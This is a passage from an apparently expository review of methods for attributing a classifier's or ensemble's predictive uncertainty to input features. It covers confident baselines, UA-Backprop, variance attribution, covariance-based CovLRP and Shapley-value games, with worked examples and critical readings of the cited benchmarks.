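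The remedy is to use a baseline input that the model classifies confidently. In the two-feature model, the input (3, 2) has a logit of 5 and an entropy of only 0.040 nats. Integrated gradients from this baseline to (2, −1.5) give +0.138 for x1 and +0.484 for x2. Both features now count as raising the uncertainty, and together they account for 0.623 of the 0.663 nats of entropy at (2, −1.5).

| Method | Score of x1 | Score of x2 | Sum |
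|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input | −0.235 | +0.176 | −0.059 |
| Integrated gradients from (0, 0) | −0.121 | +0.091 | −0.030 |
| Integrated gradients from (3, 2) | +0.138 | +0.484 | +0.623 |
| Removing one feature at a time | +0.188 | +0.298 | +0.486 |

The choice of (3, 2) was arbitrary, though. Choosing (5, 0), which also has a logit of 5, would give x1 twice the score of x2.

### A confident baseline for images

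In *Attribution of Predictive Uncertainties in Classification Models*, Perez, Skalski and colleagues (2021) generate a confident baseline for each image with a variational autoencoder, a pair of networks. The encoder compresses an image into a short list of numbers, and the decoder turns such a list back into an image. The space of these lists is the latent space, and points in its central region usually decode into realistic images.

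The method starts from the uncertain image's encoding and searches the latent space for a point whose latent numbers are typical of realistic images. The image decoded from that point must resemble the original, and the classifier must assign it to the same class with almost no uncertainty. For an ambiguous 4, the result might be a similar but unmistakable 4. CLUE uses a similar search.

Perez and colleagues then draw a straight line from the baseline to the original in the latent space and decode each point on it, which gives a series of realistic images that change gradually. A straight line between the images themselves would be a cross-fade, where gradients tend to be noisy because a mixture of two faces looks unlike anything in the training data. They add up the entropy gradients along the decoded series and assign them to pixels. A short cross-fade at the end corrects for differences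 between the decoded image and the original. Since the baseline's entropy is almost zero, the scores add up to nearly all of the original's entropy.

To test the maps, the researchers blurred pixels in order of their attributed contribution to the uncertainty and recorded the largest fall in entropy up to each point. This is a form of feature flipping. Blurring also makes an image less natural, so a fall in entropy does not prove that the blurred pixels caused the uncertainty. The tests used MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and three yes-or-no tasks on photographs of celebrities' faces. The table gives the average fall in entropy at the 5% point of the curve for MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, and at the 10% point for the faces. Progress along the curve is measured by the images' information content.

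| Method | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | Smile | Arched eyebrows | Bags under eyes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients, plain baseline | 50.8% | 19.6% | 8.5% | 10.4% | 13.1% |
| Integrated gradients, confident baseline | 87.2% | 43.1% | 21.5% | 24.4% | 17.9% |
| Confident baseline and latent path | 86.6% | 38.6% | 38.9% | 27.8% | 23.3% |
| CLUE | 28.9% | 7.6% | 3.1% | 5.0% | 1.0% |

The confident baseline improved the results on all five tasks. The latent path helped only with the faces, probably because the small grey images in the other tasks are so similar to their baselines that a cross-fade between them still looks realistic. Even the best method removed less than 40% of the entropy on every face task. The results also depend strongly on the amount of blurring. The researchers used the weakest blur that maximised the uncertainty of predictions on fully blurred images, and stronger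 blurring made every method look worse.

The method needs a generative model that can produce realistic images of the kind being classified. It also takes the classifier's decision as given when it chooses the baseline. If the ambiguous digit is really a 9 and the classifier leans towards 4, the map shows what keeps the digit from being a clear 4. A user could see these features as flaws in a 4 and miss that the decision is wrong.

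### Dividing the uncertainty backwards through the network

*Gradient-based Uncertainty Attribution for Explainable Bayesian Deep Learning* (Wang, Joshi and colleagues, 2023) proposed UA-Backprop, which needs neither a generative model nor a separate search for each image. The method is designed to produce pixel scores that are never negative and add up to the full uncertainty, and to avoid the tiny gradients that make plain uncertainty maps look like scattered dots. It divides the uncertainty in three steps, working backwards from the output.

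1. **From the uncertainty to the class probabilities.** Entropy is already a sum over classes, so each class c receives its own term, −p_c log p_c, where p_c is the ensemble's average probability. For aleatoric uncertainty, the class receives the average of the members' terms. The difference between the two is its share of the epistemic uncertainty.
2. **From the probabilities to the logits.** Each class passes its share on to all the logits of each ensemble member, in proportions that add up to 1. The proportions depend on how strongly each logit affects the class's probability, and the class's own logit receives the most.
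3. **From the logits to the pixels.** An existing gradient method makes a map of the pixels that affect each logit. UA-Backprop drops the signs and rescales each map so that it adds up to 1. It then multiplies each map by the uncertainty assigned to its logit, adds the maps up over the classes and averages them over the members.

In the running example, we can let x1 be the logit of class A and −x2 that of class B, because only the difference between logits matters. The first step assigns 0.295 nats to class A and 0.368 to class B, although B is less probable. The second step, with the method's scaling constants set to 1, assigns 0.283 to A's logit and 0.380 to B's. The third step assigns 0.319 to x1 and 0.344 to x2, which add up to the full 0.663 nats.

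The result depends on how the network represents its decision. Suppose another network uses x1 + x2 as the logit of class A and always gives class B a logit of zero. It returns the same probabilities for every input, but the same calculation gives 0.366 for x1 and 0.297 for x2, which reverses the order of the features. Completeness therefore guarantees that the scores have the right total, but not that they are divided correctly among the features. Since the scores are never negative, the map also cannot show which features made the model more certain.

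Wang and colleagues tested the method on ensembles trained on MNIST, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN (photographs of house numbers). They blurred up to 2% or 5% of the pixels, starting with those that contributed most to epistemic uncertainty, and recorded the largest fall in that uncertainty. They left out aleatoric uncertainty because blurring is likely to increase it.

UA-Backprop lowered the uncertainty most on average, by 60.7%. Blur integrated gradients, which follow a path from a blurred version of the image to the original, lowered it by 58.1%, ordinary integrated gradients by 55.9%, the plain gradient by 54.1% and CLUE by 39.4%. But UA-Backprop came first in only one of the eight combinations of dataset and pixel limit. At the 5% limit, blur integrated gradients lowered the uncertainty by 97.1% on CIFAR-10, compared with 84.8% for UA-Backprop, and by 89.6% on SVHN, compared with 75.8%.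 Their average was lower mainly because they did poorly on MNIST. UA-Backprop therefore performs more evenly, and it is faster because it needs only one backward pass.

The maps can also improve training by giving some regions of an image more weight than others. In tests with between 500 and 4,000 training images per dataset, maps from UA-Backprop raised average accuracy from 48.8% to 51.4%. Maps from ordinary integrated gradients raised it to 50.7%, so most of the gain did not depend on the new method.

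### A separate output for the variance

A network's uncertainty is easier to explain if it is one of the network's outputs. In *Identifying Drivers of Predictive Aleatoric Uncertainty* (2025), Iversen, Witzke and colleagues add a second output neuron for the variance to networks that predict a number, then apply an ordinary attribution method to that neuron. They call this variance feature attribution.

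The training data contain no correct values for the variance, so the network has to learn it from its own errors. For a predicted mean μ and variance σ², the loss on an example with true value y is

log σ² + (y − μ)² / σ²

The second term penalises large errors where the network predicted a small variance, and the first prevents it from predicting a large variance everywhere. If the squared errors on similar inputs average 4, the average loss is 4.00 for a predicted variance of 1, 3.02 for a variance of 16, and 2.39, the minimum, for the correct variance of 4. Training with this loss from the start can be unstable, so the researchers first train the network to predict only the mean. A practitioner can therefore add the variance output to an existing network and continue training it.

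The variance neuron also makes more attribution methods available. One is layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes a score backwards from layer to layer according to each neuron's contribution. Wang and colleagues had ruled it out for entropy because the softmax and entropy functions violate its requirements. It can be applied to the variance neuron, which is an ordinary output. However, this neuron represents only aleatoric uncertainty. All the experiments concern numerical predictions, although the paper suggests using entropy or logits for classifiers.

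Iversen and colleagues tested the approach on artificial data with a known source of noise. Of the 75 features, 70 determined the mean and the other five determined the amount of noise. They explained the 200 test cases with the highest predicted uncertainty and ranked the features by their average score. Integrated gradients, relevance propagation and Shapley values, all applied to the variance neuron, ranked the five noise features highest. CLUE placed about four of them in its top five, and the Shapley method of Watson and colleagues placed three. For the 200 cases with the lowest uncertainty, the three variance methods still found nearly all five, while CLUE found almost none.

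These rankings are averages over 200 cases. For individual cases in the same kind of data, the top five features included on average 38% of the true noise features with integrated gradients, 41% with relevance propagation and 70% with Shapley values. A developer could rely on any of the three methods to learn which features generally make the data noisy. But a user asking about one prediction would see only about two of the five true noise features with integrated gradients.

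The choice of attribution method mattered even more for images. The researchers made 500,000 pictures, each with a white digit and a grey digit. The white digit was the mean of the value to predict, and the grey digit was its standard deviation. For a white 7 and a grey 2, about 95% of the values lie between 3 and 11. An explanation of the variance should highlight the grey digit. Relevance propagation gave that digit 94% of the total score, but integrated gradients gave it only 38% and the white digit 62%. This may be because integrated gradients multiplies each pixel's average gradient by x_i − b_i, the pixel's difference from the baseline. If the baseline is black, this difference is larger for a white pixel than for a grey one, so the white pixel receives a larger score for the same gradient.

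Because real datasets rarely come with a known source of noise, Iversen and colleagues added random changes to the three features with the highest scores and checked whether the predicted variance then matched the model's errors less closely. In data on the control of an aircraft, the correlation between the variance and the squared errors fell by 0.14 with integrated gradients and 0.17 with Shapley values. In a dataset of only 1,599 red wines, the correlation hardly changed with any method. The researchers concluded that uncertainty is harder to learn and explain when data are scarce.

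In *Understanding Deep Neural Networks Through Input Uncertainties*, Thiagarajan, Kim and colleagues (2018) trained a network to predict household energy use from 29 features, two of which were random numbers. The network also output a variance, which was much larger for high energy use. A score based on gradient × input, which combined each feature's effects on the mean and the variance, ranked both random features low.

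With the network's weights fixed, the researchers then calculated how much less reliable each input would have to be for the predicted variance to grow by a factor of up to 2.5 while the mean stayed the same. This identified the random features as the source of the large variances. When the researchers retrained the network without them, the variances shrank significantly, though the paper gives no figures. The explanation therefore led to a change that reduced the uncertainty, and a fall in entropy after blurring cannot show that an explanation has done this.

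### When the same inputs drive the prediction and its uncertainty

In the artificial tests, the researchers separated the features that determine the mean from those that determine the noise. Iversen and colleagues expect the two sets to overlap in reality, and they did in a recent application to spacecraft.

A satellite's gyroscopes measure its rotation, but their errors accumulate. Star trackers, which determine the satellite's orientation from the positions of stars, do not drift but are noisier and slower. In *Attribution and Uncertainty Behavior of Learned Residual Gyro Correction for Gyro-Stellar Estimation*, De Lucas Alvarez, Laux and colleagues (2026) trained a network to correct the gyroscope, using one-second windows of simulated mission data from a gyroscope and two star trackers. For each of three axes, the network predicts a correction and the logarithm of its variance. The corrections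 reduced the average error by about 90%, and the variance was fairly well calibrated under normal conditions. About 64% of the true values lay within one standard deviation of the prediction, compared with the ideal 68%.

The researchers applied integrated gradients to both outputs, the correction and the variance. The gyroscope's y-axis scored highest for both, while the star trackers contributed almost nothing to either. Both outputs also depended mainly on the same moments within the window, although the scores for the variance were spread slightly more widely. In this network, the average explanation of the uncertainty therefore added little to the explanation of the correction.

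It also changed little when the sensors deteriorated. De Lucas Alvarez and colleagues added noise, vibration and drift to the simulated data and made the star trackers freeze for seconds at a time. The predicted variance rose as the disturbances grew, but the average scores stayed concentrated on the same inputs and moments. The researchers suggest that such explanations could help identify which sensor caused a rise in uncertainty. The results for the star trackers give little support for this, because their scores stayed close to zero throughout. The network may ignore the star trackers, or their information may be redundant, and the researchers propose testing this by removing those inputs.

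The researchers also trained an ensemble of five such networks. Disagreement among their corrections distinguished normal from disturbed conditions more clearly than the predicted variance did, so it is the better warning signal. But integrated gradients on the variance output cannot attribute that disagreement to input features, and the researchers left that problem to future work.

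## How can disagreement within an ensemble be traced to features?

In the gyroscope study, disagreement between networks was a better warning signal than the predicted variance, but attributing the variance output could not explain that disagreement. *Explaining Predictive Uncertainty by Exposing Second-Order Effects* (Bley, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2024) proposes a method that can trace such disagreement to input features. It applies an ordinary feature attribution to each network in the ensemble and then calculates how the attributions vary across networks.

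### From variance to pairs of features

The uncertainty to explain is the variance of the members' outputs. For M members with outputs y_m and an average of ȳ, it is

s² = (1/M) Σ_m (y_m − ȳ)²

Multiplying out the square gives a weighted sum of products, each of two members' outputs:

s² = (1/M) Σ_m y_m² − (1/M²) Σ_m Σ_m' y_m y_m'

For two members, the variance is ¼y₁² + ¼y₂² − ½y₁y₂. One can therefore attribute each product to the features separately and add the results with the same weights to get the attribution of the variance.

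A product of two outputs can be divided among pairs of features. If one member outputs 2x1 − x2 and the other outputs x2, their product is 2x1x2 − x2², which has one term for the pair x1 and x2 and another for x2 paired with itself. Bley and colleagues took their rule for such products from Eberle, Büttner and colleagues (2020), who used it in *Building and Interpreting Deep Similarity Models* to explain why a network rates two inputs as similar. Their similarity score is also a sum of products of network outputs. The rule gives the pair (i, j) the first member's attribution to feature i multiplied by the second member's attribution to feature j.

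Adding up these products with the weights from the variance formula gives a covariance:

R_ij = (1/M) Σ_m (R_im − R̄_i)(R_jm − R̄_j)

Here R_im is member m's attribution to feature i, and R̄_i is its average over the members. The diagonal entry R_ii is the variance of feature i's attribution, so it is large if the members disagree about that feature. The entry R_ij is positive if members that give feature i an above-average attribution tend to do the same for feature j, and negative if they tend to give feature j a below-average one.

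The user can choose the underlying attribution method. The resulting method is called CovLRP with layer-wise relevance propagation and CovGI with gradient × input. Both need one attribution per ensemble member, so the amount of computation grows in proportion to the size of the ensemble.

### Two members whose disagreements cancel

At the input x1 = 1, x2 = 1, the ensemble members 2x1 − x2 and x2 both output 1, so the variance of their outputs is zero. The first member's attributions are 2 for x1 and −1 for x2, and the second member's are 0 and 1. The attributions for each feature therefore have a variance of 1 across the two members. The member with the higher attribution for x1 has the lower attribution for x2, so the covariance between the two features' attributions is −1.

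| | x1 | x2 |
|---|---|---|
| **x1** | 1 | −1 |
| **x2** | −1 | 1 |

The four entries add up to the variance, which is zero. The members disagree about both features, but at this input the two disagreements cancel. An attribution for the averaged prediction would not show this, because it would give x2 a score of zero, the average of −1 and 1, as if x2 had no effect in either member.

The variance of this ensemble is (x1 − x2)², so the members agree only when the two features are equal. If x2 changes from 1 to −1, the outputs become 3 and −1 and the variance rises to 4.

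### Conservation, irrelevance and the Hessian

Bley and colleagues proved that the matrix inherits two properties from the underlying attributions. The first is conservation, which means that if each member's attributions add up to its output, the entries of the matrix add up to the variance. The second is preservation of irrelevance, which means that if every member gives a feature a score of zero, all entries involving that feature are zero. A feature that matters a great deal to the prediction can also have zero entries, and so contribute nothing to the variance, if every member gives it the same score, such as 5.

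The condition for conservation often fails slightly in practice. Each unit in a network usually adds a constant, the bias, to its weighted sum, and the propagation rule that Bley and colleagues used assigns part of the score to these biases instead of the features. For the related similarity method, Eberle and colleagues proved conservation only for networks of rectified linear units without biases. For example, the ensemble members 2x + 1 and 2x − 1 always differ by 2, so their variance is 1. Both attribute 2x to the feature, so the covariance matrix is zero and explains none of this variance. Integrated gradients have a similar gap, because disagreement at the baseline has no effect on the matrix.

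When the members are piecewise linear, as networks of rectified linear units are, CovGI also has a direct link to the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives:

R_ij = ½ · (∂²s² / ∂x_i ∂x_j) · x_i x_j

This follows from differentiating the variance twice. Within one linear piece, each member's second derivatives are zero, so only products of first derivatives remain, and they form twice the covariance of the members' gradients. In the example, the second derivatives of (x1 − x2)² are 2 for each feature and −2 for the pair. Halving them and multiplying by the feature values at (1, 1) gives the matrix above.

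Both first derivatives are zero at (1, 1), so sensitivity analysis gives both features a score of zero there. Yet changing either feature alone would make the members disagree. Bley and colleagues argue that such second-order effects dominate predictive uncertainty because variance is computed from products. They conclude that first-order methods are poorly suited to explaining it.

The covariance can also distinguish between features in a case where removing them could not. In the earlier ensemble, one member multiplied x1 by 1.1 and the other by 0.9, while both gave x2 a weight of 1. At the unfamiliar input (40, −39.5), removing either feature brought the single model's entropy to zero. CovGI on the logits gives x1 a variance of 16 and x2 a variance of zero, which correctly identifies x1 as the feature the members weight differently. It gives the same scores at (40, −20), where the disagreement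 hardly affects the members' probabilities because both predict class A with near certainty. At (2, −1.5), the entropy is close to its maximum because the two features conflict in both members. The members hardly disagree there, so the logits have a variance of only 0.04 and CovGI has little to attribute.

### One score per feature

A matrix with an entry for every pair of features soon becomes too large to read. An image of 224 by 224 pixels has about 50,000 pixels, so its matrix has about 2.5 billion entries. Bley and colleagues therefore consider two ways to reduce the matrix to one score per feature. The diagonal summary keeps each R_ii and discards the interactions. The marginal summary adds up each row, which divides every interaction equally between its two features.

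The table applies both to the ensemble with members 2x1 − x2 and x2.

| Input (x1, x2) | Members' outputs | Variance | Diagonal scores | Marginal scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 | 1 and 1 | 0 | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| 1, −1 | 3 and −1 | 4 | 1, 1 | 2, 2 |
| 1.5, 1 | 2 and 1 | 0.25 | 2.25, 1 | 0.75, −0.5 |

The marginal scores add up to the variance in every row. For linear members and a baseline of zero, they are also the variance's Shapley values. A score can be negative, as it is for x2 in the last row. Removing x2 would change the outputs to 3 and 0 and raise the variance from 0.25 to 2.25, so it makes sense to count x2 as lowering the uncertainty.

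The diagonal scores cannot be negative, and their sum may be far from the variance. They are identical in the first two rows, although the ensemble is certain in one case and highly uncertain in the other. For linear members, a diagonal score is the variance that would remain if every other feature were zero. With x1 alone, the outputs at (1, 1) would be 2 and 0. This might help a developer find features that the ensemble has not learned to use consistently, even for an input where the disagreements cancel. But it would mislead a user who wants to know how uncertain the ensemble is about the present case, since at (1, 1) there is no uncertainty.

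### The benchmark

Bley and colleagues compared the methods on seven datasets with numeric targets, including California house prices, Seoul bicycle rentals and French electricity prices. For each dataset, they trained ten networks on the same data, each with hidden layers of 900, 600 and 300 units.

The researchers used feature flipping as the test. They drew each replacement value from an estimate of the feature's distribution given the features not yet replaced, which helps keep the altered inputs plausible. They then measured the area under the curve of the remaining variance, averaged over the 100 test cases with the highest uncertainty. A smaller area means the uncertainty fell faster.

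They repeated the test with Monte Carlo dropout, using ten random versions of a single network of the same design, with a dropout rate of 10%. The table gives averages over the seven datasets. "Plain" methods treat the variance as a single output and attribute it directly to the features.

| Method | Ten separate networks | Monte Carlo dropout |
|---|---|---|
| CovLRP, diagonal | 0.269 | 0.354 |
| CovLRP, marginal | 0.284 | 0.382 |
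| Plain relevance propagation | 0.288 | 0.398 |
| CovGI, diagonal | 0.291 | 0.371 |
| Shapley value sampling | 0.303 | 0.438 |
| Plain integrated gradients | 0.333 | 0.422 |
| Plain gradient × input | 0.338 | 0.432 |
| CovGI, marginal | 0.343 | 0.434 |
| Sensitivity analysis | 0.482 | 0.510 |

CovLRP with the diagonal summary had the best average for both kinds of ensemble. With separate networks, it was best or tied for best on six datasets, but on kin8nm Shapley sampling scored 0.357 and CovLRP-diagonal 0.375. With Monte Carlo dropout, it was again best or tied on six, and CovGI-diagonal was best on the bicycle data. Some of the differences are tiny, such as 0.396 and 0.397 for the diagonal and marginal versions of CovLRP on wine quality with separate networks. The paper gives no margins of error.

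The choice of attribution method mattered about as much as the covariance. Even without the covariance, relevance propagation scored better than CovGI-diagonal for separate networks, though not for Monte Carlo dropout. Bley and colleagues attribute CovLRP's advantage over CovGI to relevance propagation being more robust. Eberle and colleagues describe the underlying problem, which is that gradients become larger, more variable and less informative as a network gets deeper.

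The diagonal summary did better than the marginal one even though it ignores part of the variance. Bley and colleagues suggest that interactions are hard to assign to single features and are reliable only near the original input, while the test moves further from that input as it replaces more features. The worked example shows this effect. At (1, 1), x1 has a marginal score of 0, but setting x2 to zero removes the interaction and raises that score to 1. The diagonal score of x1 stays at 1. The researchers offer this only as a possible explanation, and the benchmark does not test it separately.

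In this benchmark, the covariance formula improves on plain gradient × input, a first-order method, only when the diagonal summary removes the interactions between features. For networks without biases, gradient × input applied to the variance gives exactly twice the marginal CovGI score, so the two methods rank features identically. As expected, their results are nearly equal, at 0.338 and 0.343. The formula's benefit in this test therefore comes from separating the effects of single features from those of pairs, rather than from including more of the second-order effects.

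Feature flipping uses only the order of the scores, so it cannot detect that the diagonal scores have the wrong total. It also could not reveal the fault at (1, 1), where the diagonal summary indicates uncertainty about a prediction that is certain, because the researchers tested only the most uncertain cases. A user should therefore read the diagonal scores alongside the variance.

Schiller and colleagues, who later tested the diagonal version against several other criteria, note that it requires attributions that are linear in the prediction and add up to it, which rules out methods based on random sampling. If each member's attribution contains its own sampling error, the covariance formula counts that error as disagreement between the members.

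### Glasses and hats missing from the training data

One use of the method is to find what a training set lacks. Bley and colleagues tested this on CelebA, a collection of over 200,000 celebrity photographs labeled for visible features. They removed every training picture that showed eyeglasses and trained an ensemble of five image networks to classify faces as male or female. Next, they copied the ensemble and trained the copy further on the omitted pictures. They repeated the experiment with hats.

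The test set was 30,000 CelebA photographs in which people had outlined each feature, so the researchers could add up the uncertainty scores within the glasses or the hat. Among the test images with the omitted feature, they selected the 100 in which the additional training had reduced uncertainty most. CovLRP-diagonal assigned much of the uncertainty to the glasses or hats before this training, and a much smaller share afterwards. Accuracy rose from 97.9% to 98.2% in the glasses experiment and from 98.0% to 98.3% in the hat experiment, or about 90 more correctly classified images in each.

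This is stronger evidence than feature flipping alone, because the researchers knew what was missing and could check the map against it. But they chose images on which the remedy had worked especially well, so the result does not show how often the method would highlight glasses in ordinary uncertain images. They also did not compare CovLRP with other attribution methods on this task. The gain in accuracy shows that the additional pictures helped, but not that a developer could have identified the gap from the maps, because the researchers had chosen the pictures in advance.

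The members of an ensemble may also agree about something they have not learned. *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* (2026), on networks that replace engineering simulations, warns that members with highly correlated predictions give narrow uncertainty estimates even when their shared prediction is inaccurate. If all five face networks had made the same mistake about glasses, the variance would have been low and the maps would have shown little. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) argues that the size of the disagreement can also reflect the networks' random starting weights, not only the data.

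### Electricity prices during a storm

The interactions proved useful in the paper's other application. Bley and colleagues trained ten networks to predict the next day's 24 hourly electricity prices in Germany. The inputs were the previous 48 hourly prices and 48 hours of data on renewable production and electricity demand, with half of that data coming from past values and half from forecasts. They trained the networks on data for 2019 and used data for 2020 to decide when to stop training. To explain the uncertainty of a whole day, they added up the covariance matrices for the 24 predicted prices.

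Relevance propagation always gives a score of zero to a feature whose value is zero, even if that value is informative. The researchers therefore first replaced each input value x with four values, 1 − x, 1 + x, 2 − x and 2 + x, which cannot all be zero at once.

One example covers 9 to 11 February 2020, when a storm known in Germany as Sabine caused extremely high wind power production. S&P Global's *Wind records tumble as storm hits Northwest Europe, with more to come* (2020) reported that European wind turbines reached a record 109 gigawatts on the Sunday afternoon and that negative hourly prices spread from Germany and Denmark to Sweden and Finland. CovLRP attributed the ensemble's uncertainty to negative past prices, high renewable production, especially at night, and low demand at night and on the weekend. It also showed strong interactions around midnight between high renewable production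 and low demand.

This combination led the researchers to residual demand, which is electricity demand minus renewable production. When it is low, fossil-fuel power stations have to reduce their output. This is expensive, so their operators may prefer to sell electricity below cost, which can make prices more volatile.

The earlier two-member ensemble illustrates why the interaction was informative. Let x1 be renewable production and x2 demand, each measured from its average. The variance, (x1 − x2)², is zero at (1, 1), where both are high, but 4 at (1, −1), where production is high and demand is low. The diagonal scores are the same in both cases, so only the interaction distinguishes them. This simple formula gives the same uncertainty when demand is high and production is low, but in the real networks the researchers found a negative correlation between uncertainty and residual demand.

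They found this correlation when they extended the analysis to all of February 2020. Production and demand also consistently contributed a lot to the uncertainty when residual demand was low. This supports the hypothesis about the ensemble, although the month includes the three stormy days that had suggested it.

It is less clear that the ensemble's uncertainty measured price volatility, as the researchers intended, because networks can also disagree when their training data include few similar days. SMARD (2020), a German electricity market data service, counted 84 hours with negative prices in February 2020, compared with nine in February 2019. The average price was 21.92 euros per megawatt-hour, about half that of a year earlier, and the lowest was −32.14 euros, compared with −4.09. The networks had trained only on data from 2019, which may have included few days like those in February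 2020.

Bley and colleagues expect forecasts based on supply and demand to become less precise as renewable production grows. But if the networks disagree because their training data included few days with low residual demand, training on more such days should reduce the disagreement. If prices on those days are inherently volatile, the networks may need other inputs, such as fuel prices, which affect whether operators sell below cost. Retraining the ensemble on data from later years and comparing its disagreement with its actual errors would help distinguish the two explanations.

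## How can uncertainty be divided fairly among the features?

The marginal summary of an ensemble's covariance matrix divides every interaction equally between two features. Shapley values extend this idea to interactions among any number of features and to any measure of uncertainty. Lloyd Shapley introduced them in 1953 to share the payoff of a cooperative game among its players. In most feature attributions that use them, the features are the players and the prediction is the payoff. Watson and colleagues replaced the prediction with its entropy, so that the Shapley values attribute uncertainty to the features. Their method needs only a model's outputs, so it also works for models other than neural networks.

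### The formula and its axioms

A coalition S is a set of features whose values we know. The value function v(S) gives the payoff when we know only those features. If we then learn feature j as well, its marginal contribution is v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S). The Shapley value averages this contribution over all orders in which we could learn the features:

φ_j = Σ_S [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] · [ v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S) ]

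The sum runs over every coalition S that does not contain j, and d is the number of features. The first factor is the share of orders in which exactly the features in S come before j. With two features there are two orders, so each contribution has a weight of one half.

This is the only formula that satisfies four axioms:

- Efficiency: the scores add up to the payoff with all features known minus the payoff with none known.
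- Symmetry: two features that make the same contribution to every coalition receive the same score.
- Sensitivity: a feature that contributes nothing to any coalition receives zero.
- Linearity: if a payoff is a weighted sum of two other payoffs, its scores are the same weighted sum of their scores.

An ensemble's total entropy is the sum of an aleatoric and an epistemic part, so, by linearity, a feature's scores for the two parts add up to its score for the total.

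### Shapley values for the two-feature model

For the earlier model, let v(S) be the entropy when we set the features outside S to zero. At x1 = 2 and x2 = −1.5, the entropy is 0.693 nats with neither feature, 0.365 with x1 alone, 0.475 with x2 alone and 0.663 with both.

| Order | Contribution of x1 | Contribution of x2 |
|---|---|---|
| x1 first, then x2 | −0.328 | +0.298 |
| x2 first, then x1 | +0.188 | −0.218 |
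| Average (Shapley value) | −0.070 | +0.040 |

Removing either feature from the complete input lowers the entropy, yet the two Shapley values have opposite signs. Removing a feature reverses only the contribution it makes when added second, when it conflicts with the other feature and raises the entropy, by 0.188 for x1 and 0.298 for x2. The Shapley value also counts the contribution a feature makes when added first, which lowers the entropy because no other evidence conflicts with it. This decrease is larger than the increase for x1, which is the stronger evidence, but smaller for x2, so x1 has a negative Shapley value and x2 a positive one.

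Which score is more useful depends on what the user already knows. A doctor who suspects that one of two conflicting test results is wrong needs the removal scores, because the other result will stay in the record. The Shapley values give each result's average effect, which also counts its effect when the other is unknown.

The Shapley values sum to −0.030, the same total as the integrated gradients from a baseline of zero, so they also do not explain why the model is uncertain. If we instead fill in absent features from the confidently classified input (3, 2), the scores at (2, −1.5) are +0.119 for x1 and +0.504 for x2, which account for 0.623 of the 0.663 nats of uncertainty. The axioms make the division fair only for a given value function, and they do not determine which function to use.

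### Five possible payoffs

Watson and colleagues compare several value functions. Let P be the distribution of the outcome when all features are known, and P_S the distribution when only the features in S are known. Two of the functions, both from earlier work, measure how far P_S is from P. One uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, D(P ‖ P_S) = Σ P log(P / P_S), and the other uses the cross-entropy, −Σ P log P_S. These differ only by the entropy of P, which is the same for every coalition, so they give identical scores.

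| Game | Payoff v(S) | Sum of the scores |
|---|---|---|
| Divergence | −D(P ‖ P_S) | D(P ‖ P_∅) |
| Cross-entropy | Σ P log P_S | D(P ‖ P_∅) |
| Information gain | −H(P_S) | H(P_∅) − H(P) |
| Entropy | H(P_S) | H(P) − H(P_∅) |
| Averaged entropy | Average of H(P) over inputs that share the values in S | H(P) minus its average over all inputs |

A small case from the paper's appendix shows how the games differ. A feature X equals 1 in 80% of cases. The outcome Y is positive with a probability of 75% if X = 1 and 50% if X = 0, so its overall probability is 70%. When X = 0, the outcome is harder to predict than before we knew X, so X scores +0.119 bits in the entropy game and the information gain is −0.119 bits. X scores +0.126 bits in the divergence game, but this measures how much X changed the distribution, so a positive score doesn't show whether the outcome became more or less certain.

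The averaged entropy game gives +0.151 bits. It compares this case with the average case in which X is known, while the entropy game compares this case with one in which X is unknown.

### When the two entropy games disagree

The difference between the two entropy games can be much larger. Suppose X1 and X2 are fair bits, each 0 or 1 with equal probability, and let Y be their exclusive or, Y = X1 XOR X2, which is 1 if exactly one of them is 1. Knowing one bit gives no information about Y, but knowing both determines it.

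| Known features | Payoff in the entropy game | Payoff in the averaged entropy game |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 bit | 0 |
| One | 1 bit | 0 |
| Both | 0 | 0 |

In the entropy game, the feature that comes first contributes nothing and the one that comes second contributes −1 bit. Each feature therefore receives −0.5 bits, so both count equally as sources of the model's certainty. In the averaged game, each receives zero, because a model that has learned the function is certain about every complete input and the entropy stays at zero whichever bits we fill in.

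The entropy game averages the outcome probabilities over the possible values of the absent features and then takes the entropy, while the averaged game takes the entropy for each possible value and then averages. The same difference in order separated total from aleatoric uncertainty in an ensemble. If we know only X1, the two possible values of X2 give outputs of 100/0 and 0/100, like the two ensemble members that disagreed completely.

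Watson and colleagues used the averaged game in all their experiments because they wanted to explain predictive entropy rather than information. It is also much easier to calculate, because it needs only the model's outputs for complete inputs, while the entropy game needs the distribution of the outcome for every coalition. But the averaged game's scores explain only why a case is more or less uncertain than the average case. If a model is confident about almost everything, the scores for a confident decision are close to zero, and a user cannot learn from them what the confidence depends on.

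### What a score of zero means

An outcome is conditionally independent of a feature, given some other features, if the feature adds no information about the outcome once the others are known. For the first four games, Watson and colleagues proved that this holds exactly when the feature's contribution to the coalition of those other features is zero for every input. Shapley values for predictions lack this property. In the earlier example where Y has mean X and variance Z², Z contributes nothing to the prediction for any input, even though Y depends on Z.

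A zero contribution for one input is weaker evidence, because positive and negative effects can cancel. In another of the paper's examples, X and Z are fair bits and the probability that Y = 1 is 0.3 + 0.4X − 0.2Z. Learning that X = 1 raises this probability from 0.4 to 0.6. This changes which outcome is more probable but leaves the entropy the same, so X contributes nothing in the entropy game. Exact cancellation requires matched probabilities, and the paper proves that it almost never happens, in the mathematical sense of "almost never". Near-cancellation may still be common in finite data. Cancellation can also occur when the Shapley value averages contributions of opposite sign from different coalitions.

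The proof does not cover the averaged entropy game, and XOR is a counterexample. Each bit is essential once we know the other, yet its contribution is always zero. Dropping every feature that scores zero in this game would remove both bits and leave a model that does no better than chance.

### The number of coalitions

Computing an exact Shapley value requires the payoff of every coalition, and the number of coalitions doubles with each additional feature. With 40 features, each feature can be added to about 550 billion coalitions. Very small and very large coalitions have the most weight individually, so just over 0.1% of the coalitions cover half the total weight, as Watson and colleagues note. That is still almost 600 million coalitions, so practitioners draw coalitions at random or use faster algorithms that exploit the model's structure. Watson and colleagues used two such algorithms,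 DeepSHAP for neural networks and TreeSHAP for models made of decision trees.

### How to fill in the absent features

A model usually needs a complete input, so one has to choose values for the features outside the coalition. Marginal filling-in draws these values from the data without regard to the features in the coalition, while conditional filling-in draws only values that are plausible given those features.

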